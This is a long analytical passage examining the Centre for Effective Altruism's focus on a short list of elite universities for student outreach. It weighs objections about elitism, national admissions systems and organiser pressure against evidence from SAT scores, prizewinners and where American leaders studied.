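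The pilot took only about a fifth of the university team's hours in mid-2024. Even if the broad programmes took all the rest, they had about 40% more highly engaged members per hour of staff time that year than the pilot did. If the pilot's share was the same in 2025, either could have had more members per hour, depending on how much of the remaining time went to the broad programmes. This rough comparison is biased towards the broad programmes, because a group that gets only light support from CEA probably owes less of its success to CEA. It also counts every recruit as equally valuable, which advocates of the short list would dispute.

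### National systems

A list of top universities favours students from countries with universities on it. An able British or American student can attend one without leaving the country, whereas a German or French student has to win a place abroad, which is much harder. One reader of the launch post concluded that CEA was in effect setting a higher bar for Germans than for Americans before it would spend money to reach them. The bar would be higher even if the list had correctly identified the world's best universities, and the reader thought the very best were in Britain and the United States.

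The same reader first claimed that published rankings favour English-speaking countries, but mostly withdrew the claim after someone challenged it and a second look at the Shanghai ranking showed little support for it. The argument about admissions does not depend on this claim. The reader still wanted CEA to consider universities such as ETH Zurich, Toronto, Copenhagen, Melbourne and the National University of Singapore.

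In some countries there may be no obvious university to add. Another commenter wrote that Australia has no university whose name impresses people, and none that is hard to get into for a basic arts degree. Germany is similar, except in a few subjects where one university stands out, such as mathematics at Bonn. A short list would therefore miss most of the able students in either country. But because these students are spread across many universities, each campus group would find fewer promising ones, which weakens the case for such groups. One participant suggested that CEA might reasonably do less university outreach in such countries, but noted that Germany and Australia both seemed to have many EA members for their populations. Those members may have come through city groups or the internet, in which case funding those routes might do more than funding extra campuses.

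CEA replied that it also funded many city and national groups. All ten universities in its 2024 pilot are British or American.

### Strong groups off the list

One critic asked CEA about two groups that had flourished without being on its list. The first was at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim, the country's largest university, with 39,000 students. Five industrial engineering students founded EA NTNU in 2014, and four years later it had about 30 regular members. It has since celebrated its tenth anniversary, so it has lasted through several generations of organisers, which Stanford's group barely managed.

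EA NTNU asks much more of its members than most groups do. They have to commit three hours a week, most of which they spend on projects in small teams. The group took in 27 new members in 2021–2022, according to its annual report, and helped groups in Stockholm and Zurich copy its structure. One team tried and failed to influence how a national television appeal chose its charity. The selection process left no room for this, which the team could have learned from a quick search.

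The second group was the Positive Impact Society Erasmus (PISE) at Erasmus University Rotterdam. Joris, who went on to lead CEA's university groups team, helped to start it. *Should you use EA in your group name?* reports that PISE had 82 long-term participants when it surveyed them about its unusual name. The organisers had expected the name to help, but of the 41 people who answered, 14 would have preferred "EA Erasmus" and eight preferred PISE. The organisers came to think that their other efforts to suit Dutch students, such as a warmer atmosphere and a stronger sense of community, had helped the group more than the name had.

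Both groups show that an unlisted university can sustain a strong group and produce capable organisers. They are not evidence of how often this happens, because people remember the successes and seldom mention groups like the one in Mississippi. Lemien gave Hong Kong as an example of a less obvious university with a thriving group, but it was on CEA's 2021 list.

The NTNU group did have some outside support. CEA told the critic that it supported the group through a grant to EA Norway, and from January 2022 a grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund paid for the group's leader to work part-time. EA Funds now makes the decisions on CEA's grants to city and national groups, and CEA has phased out or merged the other help that came with them, according to CEA's *Transitioning the Community Building Grants program* (2026).

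CEA has also found that reaching many more groups has drawbacks. When it piloted a starter programme for new groups, 81 groups from more than 20 countries took part. CEA was glad to have grown so fast, but its staff were stretched and struggled to serve such different audiences at once.

### Other ways of choosing

After reading Marcel D's reply, Lemien suggested keeping a list but expanding it to 30, 50 or 80 universities. This would be difficult to staff. In 2024 the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA) university team consisted of three people, a student working about half-time and two assistants. If ten pilot universities took a fifth of their time, 50 would have taken all of it. A list of 80 would need a bigger team or much lighter support, like the support CEA already offers to everyone.

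A longer list would also need a way to rank the universities on it. Lemien proposed looking at how many students took subjects such as environmental studies or non-profit management. Other commenters thought this would be uninformative and preferred counting medallists from the international mathematics and science olympiads, graduates already active in EA, or students who took part in debating. Marcel D warned that counting active graduates would be slow to reflect change and would favour universities that had already had a good group.

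A commenter on *Most Ivy-smart students aren't at Ivy-tier schools* wanted a group at the leading public university in most American states. Private universities recruit from the whole country, but many good students stay in their own state because it is far cheaper, so students also sort themselves among the universities within each state. The University of Texas at Austin ranks below Rice, a private university in Houston, but is about ten times as large and costs a Texan roughly $40,000 less. The argument is convincing for Texas but less so for small or poor states. The University of Mississippi is often called its state's flagship, so following the proposal strictly could have sent an organiser back there.

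Other critics would choose universities by the strength of individual departments. Illinois is probably better at computer science than most of the Ivy League, but a ranking of whole universities doesn't show that. A defender of CEA's list replied that the Ivy League's prestige still attracts many of the best computer science students. American undergraduates also usually apply to a university and choose their subject later, so a department's reputation is a weak guide to who studies there. Choosing by department makes more sense for graduate students, and for countries where students apply to a particular course.

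The remaining option is to rely less on campuses. One commenter on the same post noted that an organiser choosing between two universities needs to know what share of each one's students are promising, but a funder deciding how much to spend on campus groups at all needs to know what share of promising people attend the universities that have them. If most do not, the commenter suggested putting more into online outreach, and into conferences and retreats that select people individually. CEA already does much of this. Li and colleagues report that 769 people finished its online courses in 2025, compared with 235 who finished an introductory fellowship at a pilot university and about 700 at the other groups it supports. Its main conferences, which choose attendees by application, drew 2,943 people that year. But students at other universities still have to hear about the courses and conferences,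 and on many campuses the only person likely to tell them is a volunteer running a small group.

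## The objection that the strategy entrenches elitism

Some critics would object even if the list included Michigan or ETH Zurich. They think that a movement for doing good should not seek out people who are already privileged, or that doing so harms the movement even when it finds able recruits. They argue that EA inherits the class bias of university admissions and discourages everyone else, that people from similar backgrounds overlook the same problems, and that early recruits later hire people like themselves.

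### Class bias in admissions

The universities on CEA's list admit many people partly because of advantages that money buys, although CEA did not look for rich students. In a 2022 discussion of elitism among EA members, one commenter pointed out that Harvard had accepted 33% of applicants with family ties to the university between 2014 and 2019, compared with about 6% of all applicants. Some of that gap may reflect better qualifications, but Raj Chetty and other economists have found that the most selective American universities favour rich applicants over others with the same test scores.

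Another commenter argued that Oxford's students are clever people who can also afford to be there. The university strongly advises undergraduates not to rely on earnings from a job, and even the largest student loan leaves them £2,000 to £5,000 short each year. The student newspaper *Cherwell* calculated that a student would have to work 850 hours a year to make up the difference, and found that only 20% of Oxford students had jobs, compared with 57% of students nationally. The commenter acknowledged that many students from poor families manage anyway.

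*Where is the Social Justice in EA?* extends the argument to the whole world. Some members reject diversity initiatives because they want to select on merit. The post replies that merit depends on schooling, country of birth and access to elite universities, and that bright girls in Malawi would achieve as much with the same advantages. This is a good argument that the selection is unfair, but it does not show that CEA would find better recruits elsewhere today, because a girl who never had the schooling may not yet have the skills.

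John Salter, a commenter in the discussion that Pinsent started, wanted EA organisations to take family background into account when choosing people. He thought that someone who reached Oxford from a poor family was probably much cleverer than their richer classmates. This remedy would work even if the organisations kept to a short list of universities.

Two defenders of a limited elitism saw some class bias as useful. They argued that EA careers are less secure than teaching or medicine, and that students with $50,000 of debt and a family to support will struggle to spend several hours a week on a distant risk. A commenter replied that grants can solve this problem and also provide a check, since somebody has to decide that a project deserves the money. A rich person can pursue a misguided project without persuading anyone. But this reply depends on grants being available, and Open Philanthropy's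 decision to stop paying undergraduate organisers has made family money more important.

### What the list tells everyone else

One woman from the Global South, who had spent five years in the movement and helped with CEA's work at less famous universities, used to defend EA against the charge of elitism. She wrote that her heart dropped when she read that CEA would prioritise top universities. She understood the reasoning, but she felt less "worthy" of being in EA, as if CEA had favourite children. Others had already told her that she should probably concentrate on the scientific superpowers if she wanted to work on biosecurity.

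After she published her account, several people wrote to her privately to say they felt the same. How common this is remains unclear, because people who leave for such reasons rarely announce it. She was also stepping back for other reasons, including mistreatment by people in the movement and the way its members mix work and friendship, and she was surprised that the comments were mostly about universities. Her case shows that the list hurt a committed member, but not that it made her leave.

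Jessica McCurdy of CEA replied that the idea had also made her uncomfortable when she first heard it. Like Joris, she still thought CEA should use the influence that students at top universities go on to have, which she attributed partly to "unfair advantages".

Another member made a similar argument about luck. If lucky people can do more for others, the movement should look for them, and elite universities are an easy place to find them. This argument implies nothing about whether they deserve their places or about anyone's worth as a person. The same member thought the movement should welcome far more people than it had the resources to actively recruit.

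This answers the moral accusation well, but people in the movement do not always stick to it. The two defenders of limited elitism also treated elite institutions as a sign of talent, and mentioned the backgrounds of MacAskill, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. One commenter knew somebody who chose a university for its stronger department and later learned that EA organisations, like immigration officials, marked them down for its lower overall rank. If employers treat a university's name as evidence of ability, students at other universities are right to take this as a judgement of their own ability.

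A different reply is that EA exists for its beneficiaries rather than its members. In Pinsent's discussion, DavidNash argued that the movement should choose whatever most helps those beneficiaries, who are the world's poorest people, animals and future beings. He thought members' interests matter when they affect this goal, as when people burn out, and that it is reasonable to ask the most privileged people to give back the most. In January 2026 another commenter asked why EA did not recruit the beneficiaries themselves.

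Poor people, unlike animals and future people, can join a student group, and they know things about poverty that a Stanford student does not. DavidNash's argument justifies disappointing some members if doing so helps other people more. The argument is much less persuasive if the disappointed members would have done valuable work, or if the remaining members misjudge what the beneficiaries need.

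One participant in the discussion with McCurdy doubted that other universities had much to complain about. Most student clubs get a little money from student government, and their leaders receive no pay or outside training. EA groups not on the list still received more help than that. This is a fair point about resources, but the former organiser had complained about the ranking, not a lack of money. A graduate of McMaster University in Canada took the ranking differently, sometimes envying colleagues from famous universities but often feeling proud of keeping up with them.

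### Shared blind spots

An Ivy League graduate from the American Midwest argues in *A slightly I think different slant on why EA elitism bias* that people from different places notice different problems. The writer's friends training as doctors at top hospitals mostly learn to provide excellent care, while those at lower-ranked hospitals learn to deal with bureaucracy, fight for their patients and see where American healthcare fails. The writer also recalls that many Midwesterners thought Donald Trump had a good chance in 2016, whereas his win shocked people on the coasts. A reader from Alaska added that people there know more than New Yorkers about preserving food, finding shelter and getting by when infrastructure fails, which could matter in a catastrophe.

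The election example is weak because it depends on people remembering their own forecasts correctly. The hospital example is better because it is clear how the doctors come to know more, but they gain that knowledge from where they work rather than where they studied. EA could get much of the same knowledge by hiring or consulting experienced doctors from ordinary hospitals, whereas a 19-year-old at a state university may have no experience of such hospitals.

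One commenter in the 2022 discussion thought the worst effect of elitism was on the choice of causes, because the people deciding how best to help the world were those who least needed help and knew least about how the world's problems felt. The commenter wanted EA to recruit from the least represented communities and involve local people in its recommendations. They also wanted more public debate about existential risk and more work on it through democratic governments.

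Charities working on global poverty can partly check their choices by asking people what they need and measuring whether a programme works. AI safety is harder to check, because researchers cannot wait for a catastrophe to find out whether they chose the right problem. A group whose members all misjudge the dangers in the same way could continue for years without discovering the mistake.

Another commenter thought that a group's habits mattered more than its members' backgrounds. In this commenter's view, a diverse group could still fall into groupthink if everybody read the same material, while people from only 10 or 20 universities could avoid it by testing their ideas with the people they meant to help. Other critics cite research on collective intelligence as evidence that a group's composition and its members' freedom to speak up matter more than training each person to reason well.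 Both may be right, but EA groups everywhere teach much the same introductory course, so adding universities might widen the range of views less than critics hope.

Elite universities may also favour particular attitudes. A participant in Pinsent's discussion quoted a 2014 essay by William Deresiewicz, who had taught at Yale. Deresiewicz thought elite education produced students who were talented and driven but also timid and lacking in curiosity. In his view, leadership at these universities meant only getting to the top. The participant suspected that this mindset had contributed to the collapse of FTX and to the race between AI companies, because giving money to people with impressive CVs often means giving it to people who want status.

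Deresiewicz was generalising from his own students, and the link to FTX and AI companies is a guess. But even the two defenders of limited elitism listed ambition and desire for power among the traits that prestigious institutions select for, and altruism among those they do not. A strategy that aims to put its recruits in positions of power therefore depends on the groups being able to tell which ambitious students also care about other people.

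### Hiring from the same networks

The critic who asked CEA about the groups in Trondheim and Rotterdam also asked whether hiring a small set of people for a few campuses would lock CEA into being unrepresentative of a global movement. The critic thought CEA already hired largely through personal networks at universities near its headquarters. If EA grew quickly, those early choices could be very hard to reverse.

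CEA did not address this question in its detailed reply to the critic, as a later commenter pointed out. In a separate reply about hiring, CEA estimated that about 14 of its roughly 18 new full-time staff in the previous year were hired through open application rounds. That is good evidence that CEA did not fill most of its jobs privately. But CEA also encouraged promising people it knew to apply, and the figures do not show where the successful applicants had studied.

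Another reader defended the use of networks, arguing that founders in every field rely on them and that graduates of universities such as Harvard and Stanford have an advantage in every industry. These graduates often share a culture and a way of communicating that makes it easier to trust each other, and the reader considered trust as important as ability when choosing leaders.

The comparison with other employers is limited because an employer usually has a particular job to fill and can soon see whether the new person does it well. CEA was choosing which students would hear about EA most often. Some of them would later help decide what the whole movement should work on, and there is no quick test of whether they decide well. Other employers may also rely on the same shortcut. One commenter in Pinsent's discussion thought that grant-makers used credentials more than they would like because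 they lacked the time and knowledge to assess people properly.

There is a little evidence from an employer that tries to avoid favouring graduates of elite universities. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with many EA staff, gives applicants test tasks and does not record where they studied. Someone who had helped to screen perhaps 10,000 applicants for more than 50 jobs there had noticed no relationship between an elite background and performance, either on the tasks or at work. A colleague was surprised, because five of the 12 people on the longtermism team had been to universities such as Yale and Oxford.

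The first person then found that 13 of 41 research and executive staff (32%) had studied or done postdoctoral work at one of the world's top 25 universities. This was true of five of the 12 people who managed others and eight of the 29 who did not. By comparison, 22% of respondents to a 2019 survey of the movement had attended a top-20 university. These numbers are small and the definitions differ. Without data on the applicants, nobody can tell whether graduates of top universities did better on the tasks or simply applied more often. The figures do show that an employer can hire many such graduates without favouring them.

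The colleague also argued that a university's name is most useful for filling internships and junior jobs, since young applicants have few of the references and past projects that employers can use to judge older ones. If so, the bias is strongest at the start of a career, when an internship can determine who gets the experience that later employers look for. A small initial advantage could then last for decades, even if nobody hiring for senior jobs cared about universities.

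The people who run CEA's own programmes show that outsiders can get in. Joris came from the Rotterdam group, and the organiser from Chile who joined his team doubted they would have done so if CEA had not helped to start a group there. CEA's support for other universities therefore brought in at least one of the people who now run its programmes. The critic's worry becomes more serious the more of that support CEA gives up to pay for the pilot.

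### Recruits as separate investments

Another participant in the exchange with McCurdy argued that CEA treats each new person as a separate investment and asks how much that person will add, when it should ask how its recruitment as a whole affects the movement. The critic also argued that trying to place individuals in powerful positions means accepting the existing distribution of power. The critic would rather build a diverse community that could think well about how to change the world, and thought it might be better to start a group in Chile than another at Harvard, even if the Chilean students were less qualified for existing EA jobs.

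A simple model shows how this could be true. Suppose *n* people each estimate how important a problem is, and the group uses their average. If *σ*² is the variance of each person's error, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two people's errors, then the variance of the group's error is

*σ*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

Suppose the errors of ten people with similar backgrounds have a correlation of 0.5, while those of ten people with varied backgrounds have a correlation of 0.2. If each person's error variance is *σ*², the variance of the group's average error is 0.55*σ*² for the similar group and 0.28*σ*² for the varied one. Adding another 90 people to the similar group would only reduce its figure to about 0.51*σ*², so a small varied group would judge better than a large uniform one. But if each person in the uniform group had half the error variance, ten of them would do about as well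 as the varied ten. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for EA. The model also assumes that the group listens to all its members equally, which is unlikely in a movement with a few large funders and well-known leaders.

CEA could take this objection into account without giving up its way of thinking. The value of one more recruit depends on who is already there, so a student with an unusual background may add more than another from Harvard. CEA's main measure doesn't capture this because it counts every highly engaged EA equally, no matter how many others share their background.

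Elite recruitment may also weaken the movement politically. Joel Tan, a colleague of Pinsent's, warned that a movement without popular support will struggle to win and hold political power, and he thought it could achieve the most through that power. Replying to a similar criticism elsewhere, DavidNash said that whether a movement needs broad appeal depends on its goal. Someone trying to develop alternative proteins needs entrepreneurs and tissue engineers, while someone promoting veganism needs a wide audience. AI safety includes both kinds of work. A few specialists may be enough to make progress on a technical problem, but a law to restrict AI companies needs votes, and those may be harder to win if voters see the movement as a club for Ivy League graduates.

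The participant who had compared EA groups with other student clubs raised a more practical objection to the critic's wish to make the world more equal. They replied that helping American students at less prestigious universities was neither neglected nor especially cost-effective, so EA should do it only if it led to more good elsewhere. That position is consistent for an effective altruist, but it leaves open whether a more varied movement would do more good, which was the critic's main point.

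### Pressure and poor reasoning at Columbia

In 2023 a former president of Columbia's EA group explained why he had left the movement. He had taken the introductory fellowship as a first-year student and loved it. Within three months of getting involved, he had flown to San Francisco for an EA conference and then a retreat for longtermist organisers. Almost everyone he spoke to there thought AI safety was the most important cause. He knew too little to argue, so he nodded along, and by the end he agreed with them. Several months later, after reading criticism of EA, he decided he had been "duped".

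He thought people in EA had rewarded him socially for his new opinion. Nobody asked him to justify caring about AI safety, but he had to explain himself when he stopped prioritizing it.

As president, he did much the same to other students. At the end of one fellowship he asked the participants which problem was most pressing. One chose climate change, two chose global health and two chose AI safety, although neither of the last two knew much about AI. He urged those two to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three. He also ran a retreat for newcomers from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and Penn, and felt that he had failed because none of them came away convinced. He acknowledged that he might be overestimating facilitators' influence, since people who become deeply involved often held similar views already.

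MacAskill replied that he had also felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs. He noted that a group can count new AI safety researchers much more easily than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. He mainly suggested that AI safety should have its own movement, so that EA groups could go back to asking how to do the most good. Student funding for AI safety and EA later became separate. The separation makes it clearer to students what they are joining, but one commenter feared it would also reduce conversations between people who disagree.

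McCurdy said that CEA shared many of these concerns. One of the most common reasons it declined to support a group was that the organisers agreed with EA ideas without understanding the arguments for and against them. She defended retreats as a rare chance for students to think about their lives and meet people who had acted on these ideas, though she had often felt out of place at the first few she attended.

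Columbia was a focus university, but the choice of university probably explains little of this. The former organiser from the Global South had not attended a top university, yet she too felt pressure to fit a mould and sometimes felt like a case study of her local group's "impact".

Paying organisers does not seem to be the main cause either. The Columbia president called his own pay outrageous and thought it was a waste of money that would look terrible in the campus newspaper, but he did not think it had made him take the job more seriously. McCurdy found that being paid let her spend time on her group instead of on part-time jobs. Money could still bias organisers gradually if they believed that funders preferred groups that promoted AI safety. Open Philanthropy's fellowship paid organisers at any university, so this risk was not confined to the short list.

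Growth targets are a better explanation. *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (hbesceli, 2026) says that CEA's grants encouraged organisers to push members towards certain careers. hbesceli, who managed the Community Building Grants from 2018 to 2021, judged groups mainly by examples of members who had gone on to potentially high-impact jobs. Organisers' funding therefore depended on the career decisions of the people they advised. The post compares them to a university careers adviser who keeps the job only if students enter particular professions. It calls the system a mistake but admits that its effect is hard to measure. The grants also went to city and national groups, so the incentive extended well beyond elite universities.

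Another student described how chasing numbers looked to a newcomer. Some organisers read introductory talks from a script and recorded details of conversations in a database without asking. When a friend of the student raised objections at the first session of a fellowship, the facilitators thanked him and carried on as if he had agreed. The student argued that groups can easily count the people they convince but seldom hear from those they put off, and that sceptical people are the most likely to leave. EA leaders had recently ranked the skills the movement lacked, and they placed the ability to work out what matters most above technical expertise in AI. If the student is right, the groups were losing the people with that ability.

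Tristan Katz, a reader of hbesceli's post, defended steering students. He compared organisers to science teachers, who can explain what scientists have concluded and encourage students to become climate scientists while still teaching them to question things. Another reader asked whether EA's conclusions were as secure as those of cell biology, and Katz conceded that economics might be a closer comparison.

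In June 2026, McCurdy replied to hbesceli that a question nobody acts on does not help anyone, and that CEA needed some way to see whether people were acting. She accepted that every measure has drawbacks and asked for evidence of where CEA was harming the community. The Columbia account is such evidence, but it also suggests that better measures would not be enough. The president knew that converting people was not the official goal, but he aimed for it anyway because he thought good organisers did so.

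The short list of focus universities could still make these problems worse, because CEA planned to give those universities the most staff and money for meeting its targets. If many people in AI safety come from the same few campuses, bad habits there will also spread further through the field. But moving the same targets and retreats to Ohio State would probably produce the same pressure.

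## Whether able and influential people are concentrated at top universities

The argument over the short list depends partly on where able students study and where influential people studied. According to CEA's launch post, "hundreds of thousands" of talented, ambitious and altruistic people were clustered at the world's top universities. The list could have covered only some of them. The twelve Ivy-Plus colleges (the Ivy League plus Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago) have fewer than 100,000 undergraduates in total.

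### SAT scores at Harvard and Maryland

In 2022 Aaron Bergman, a recent Georgetown graduate, tried to find out where America's best students go. He used scores on the SAT, an admissions test with a maximum of 1600, as a measure of intelligence, and compared the score ranges that universities publish. Three-quarters of Harvard's students scored at least 1460, as did a quarter of students at the University of Maryland, which ranked 59th in the country and accepted about half its applicants.

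Harvard College has about 7,000 undergraduates, more than the 5,000 that Lemien assumed, and Maryland has about 30,000. If the published SAT scores are typical of all undergraduates, about 7,500 students at Maryland and 5,250 at Harvard scored at least 1460. Maryland has over 40% more of these students, but their share of undergraduates is three times as high at Harvard.

The density determines how long it takes to find each one. An organiser who met students at random would have to talk to 67 at Harvard to find 50 with such a score, and to 200 at Maryland. At half an hour per conversation, finding each one takes 40 minutes at Harvard and two hours at Maryland. Maryland's larger total would help only if organisers could screen students quickly or had already met most of the promising ones at Harvard.

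Maryland is also a favourable example. State flagships as a whole have about 17 times as many students as the Ivy League, but their average SAT score is about 1275, compared with about 1500 for the Ivy League. If three-quarters of Ivy League students score at least 1460, only 4% or 5% of flagship students would need to do so for the flagships to have as many of these students in total. At a flagship with that percentage, an organiser would have to meet more than 20 students, on average, to find one.

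SAT scores are evidence of ability. In *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) compared students from similar backgrounds and found that those with a perfect score averaged 0.43 grade points higher in their first year than those who scored 1200. Test scores predicted these grades much better than high school grades did. But scores alone explained only 19% of the variation in first-year grades, and earning good first-year grades is very different from doing original research.

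The published ranges also leave out students who did not submit a score. Nearly all American colleges stopped requiring the test during the pandemic, so applicants with low scores had a reason to withhold them. At the colleges that Friedman and colleagues studied, students who submitted no score earned grades similar to those of students who had scored about 1300. Suppose that 60% of Maryland's students and 85% of Harvard's submitted scores, and that nobody else would have reached 1460. Each university would then have about 4,500 students at or above 1460, but their share of the student body would be more than four times as high at Harvard. These submission rates are invented, and some of Bergman's ranges may date from before colleges dropped the requirement. He was also careless in places. A reader noticed that one of his charts gave Penn State almost the same scores as Harvard, probably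 because he had confused it with the University of Pennsylvania.

Bergman also used data from his own high school, a good public school in a fairly wealthy area. He looked at students who scored at least 1560 on the SAT or 35 on the ACT and applied to Harvard, Princeton, Yale, MIT or Stanford between 2018 and 2021. Yale accepted the largest share, at 24%. If the five universities had decided independently, a student who applied to all of them would have had a 58% chance of at least one offer. Bergman guessed that the true figure was about 35%, because universities tend to favor the same applicants.

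That guess implies that about two-thirds of these excellent applicants would not have gotten into any of the five. One high school is a poor basis for a national estimate, and many of those applicants may still have gone to a university on CEA's list. All five Ivy-tier colleges Bergman applied to rejected him, but he went to Georgetown, which was a focus university.

High scorers may have spread out further since then. *Test-Optional College Admissions* (Avery, Shi and Magouirk, 2025) found that after tests became optional, elite colleges enrolled more students with high grades and lower scores, while more high scorers enrolled at less selective colleges. This may not last, because by March 2025 eight of the twelve Ivy-Plus colleges had announced they would require tests again.

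### The very best students

One commenter thought Bergman's threshold for ability was too low. They knew about 40 people who had attended training camps for the international science and mathematics olympiads or been finalists in research contests, and all but one or two were at top-ten universities. They guessed that 5,000 to 10,000 students across the four undergraduate years were this good at something academic. If 95% of them attended ten universities with about 7,000 undergraduates each, they would make up between 7% and 14% of the students there and almost none of the students elsewhere.

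Bergman's percentiles do not rule this out. Suppose ability follows a normal curve at both Harvard and Maryland, and Maryland's 75th percentile equals Harvard's 25th. If ability varies equally at the two universities, the average Harvard student is 1.35 standard deviations above the average Maryland student. A reader of CEA's launch post guessed a slightly smaller gap, of one standard deviation, between SAT scores at the best universities and the 50th best. But Maryland is less selective, so its students may vary more. The table shows how many students at each university would reach various standards if ability varied equally, and if it varied one and a half times as much at Maryland.

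| Standard | Harvard | Maryland, equal variation | Maryland, 1.5 times the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard's 25th percentile | 5,250 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Harvard's median | 3,500 | 2,700 | 3,900 |
| Harvard's 75th percentile | 1,750 | 650 | 1,700 |
| Harvard's top 1% | 70 | 4 | 110 |

Both versions fit Bergman's figures, but they differ on which university has more of the very best students. Harvard has nearly 20 times as many students as Maryland at the highest standard if variation is equal, but Maryland has more if its students vary more. Harvard has the higher density in every row, though in the last row its density could be anywhere from less than three to more than 80 times Maryland's.

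SAT scores are little help in judging whether the most able students are concentrated at top universities, because so many people score close to the maximum. Bergman found that the 75th-percentile score at roughly the 20th-highest-scoring university was only 20 points below the 75th-percentile scores at the highest-scoring ones, a difference of about two questions. He concluded that the best students at many universities were similar, but an easy test would give the same result even if their abilities were very different.

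The olympiad example suggests that Harvard's advantage grows at higher levels of ability. Admissions officers look for olympiad results and similar achievements, so they can distinguish between students with similarly high SAT scores. However, people tend to know others who went to similar universities, so one commenter's 40 acquaintances are not a fair sample.

Some outstanding students also go elsewhere because of cost or because top universities reject them. One of Bergman's readers, who had scored 1580 on the SAT, chose Maryland over a higher-ranked university because Maryland offered a full scholarship. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson applied to college at 15 with a perfect SAT score and a paper he had written alone for a major conference, and Harvard, Yale, Princeton, MIT and Stanford all rejected him. He now teaches at the University of Texas at Austin, where almost every year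 he meets undergraduates he would have been thrilled to have at MIT, though "almost every year" does not suggest large numbers on a campus of that size.

Whether ability justifies concentrating on top universities therefore depends on how exceptional recruits need to be. If AI safety needs thousands of capable engineers and researchers, Maryland has plenty of them. If progress depends on a few people with rare insight, as Chappell argued, the case for recruiting at only a few universities is stronger, though the evidence that such people are concentrated there is anecdotal.

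### Nobel Prizes and other awards

Readers of CEA's launch post debated the question using Nobel Prizes. One wrote that about a third of the United States' prizes had gone to people whose first degree was from outside the world's top 100 universities. Another replied that two-thirds had therefore gone to graduates of just 100 of the world's roughly 30,000 universities. On those figures, the average top-100 university produced about 600 times as many winners as the average university outside the top 100.

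But the reply compared American prizes with all the universities in the world. The United States has roughly 2,500 four-year colleges, of which about 40 are in the global top 100. If those 40 produced two-thirds of the winners, each produced

(2/3 ÷ 40) ÷ (1/3 ÷ 2,460) ≈ 123

times as many as the average American college outside the top 100. They are also much larger than most colleges. If each has five times as many undergraduates as the average for the rest, the advantage per student is about 25.

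A 25-fold difference in density is still a strong reason not to choose campuses at random. But it supports focusing on about 40 universities, including Michigan, Wisconsin and UCLA, and most of the 40 were never on CEA's list. Nobody in the discussion had real figures for how the prizes were divided within the top 100.

The reader who defended the focus universities used invented shares, which gave each university in the top ten nine times as many winners as each of the next 90. Correcting for size would widen that gap to 27 times as many winners per student if each of the next 90 had three times as many students as each of the top ten. The per-student figure applies when organisers cannot identify the most promising students in advance.

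The École Normale Supérieure in Paris and Caltech came first in a ranking of universities by the share of their undergraduates who go on to win a Nobel Prize, according to a news report republished by Trading Game. Each admits fewer than 250 undergraduates a year, and their rates were hundreds of times those of some larger world-class universities. This is good evidence that extreme scientific talent can be very concentrated, but CEA never listed the École Normale Supérieure and left Caltech out of its 2024 pilot. A list based on scientific ability would differ from CEA's. An organiser at such a small university would also soon run out of new students to meet.

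Nobel laureates usually took their first degrees decades ago, and few worked on anything like AI. In a post on the Centre for Effective Altruism's online forum, Buhl looked at two groups that are more relevant: 32 winners of the Turing Award (the most prestigious prize in computer science) over 20 years, and 97 founders of companies worth more than $10 billion.

| Where they took their first degree | Turing Award winners | Founders |
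|---|---|---|
| Top ten American universities | 6 | 19 |
| Other American universities | 16 | 32 |
| Oxford or Cambridge | 3 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | 7 | 46 |

Most of these people did not attend a top university, but they were much more concentrated at top universities than elsewhere. Of those who studied in the United States, 27% of the Turing Award winners and 37% of the founders attended one of the top ten universities. If these ten universities teach about 1% of American undergraduates, their students were nearly 40 times as likely as others to win a Turing Award and nearly 60 times as likely to found such a company. The Turing Award ratio could easily be wrong by half, because only six of the winners attended a top-ten university.

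Buhl also found that nine of the 32 award winners (28%) had earned their doctorates at top-ten American universities, while 19% had earned their first degrees at one. This fits the view that talent is more concentrated among graduate students. Half of the founders under 35 in the United States had attended MIT or Stanford. Buhl thought the figures justified considerable attention to top American universities, at least for finding people who might become extremely successful.

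Many of the best mathematicians study outside the United States as undergraduates, while all but two of CEA's pilot universities are American. Another commenter found that 21 of the 22 people who won the Fields Medal (one of the highest honours in mathematics) from 2002 to 2022 took their first degrees outside the United States. The other took theirs at an elite American university.

Winning a science prize depends on opportunity as well as ability. *Access to Opportunity in the Sciences* (Novosad, Asher and colleagues, 2024) found that the average science laureate grew up in a household between the 87th and 90th percentiles. Since 1901, opportunities have become more equal within countries but barely more equal between them. Counts of prizewinners therefore probably understate the talent in poorer families and countries. They are a better guide to which students have already had the education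 needed to do outstanding work, which is closer to what an organiser needs to know.

### Where American leaders studied

Business and politics are closer to what CEA meant by influence. The best data come from *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2026), which linked anonymised admissions records covering 2.4 million students to test scores and income tax records. The paper compared the 12 Ivy-Plus colleges with 12 other selective private colleges and nine selective public flagships, including Berkeley and Michigan.

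Fewer than 0.5% of Americans attend an Ivy-Plus college, but Chetty and colleagues found that these colleges had educated more than 10% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, a quarter of US senators and three-quarters of the Supreme Court justices appointed in the last half-century, a group of fewer than 20 people. Most of the chief executives and senators had still studied elsewhere.

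Other selective colleges, including the public flagships, educated a far smaller share of these leaders despite having many more students. This is the best evidence for a very short list of universities. SAT scores decline gradually down the rankings, so a list chosen for ability could easily include dozens, but the share of graduates who reach the most powerful positions drops much more sharply after the first dozen.

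The figures do not support all of CEA's choices of university. Berkeley was a focus university and is in the pilot, although it is one of the study's flagships. CEA has never listed Cornell, Dartmouth or Duke, which are Ivy-Plus colleges. The study covers only the United States, so it provides no evidence about Oxford, Cambridge or Hong Kong.

### Whether the university makes the difference

Ivy-Plus colleges may admit people who would have become influential anywhere, or they may give their students advantages that equally promising people elsewhere lack. Bergman raised this problem with Buhl's figures, since a Stanford degree could itself help someone raise money for a company.

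If top universities only select promising students and don't make them more influential, a recruiter can find equally promising people through competitions, online courses or open applications to a conference. A student Harvard narrowly rejected would be as good a recruit as one it narrowly accepted. The campus might still be the cheapest place to look, but the movement could compare its cost with that of the alternatives. If attending a top university itself makes people influential, however, equally able students found elsewhere through a competition will have less influence.

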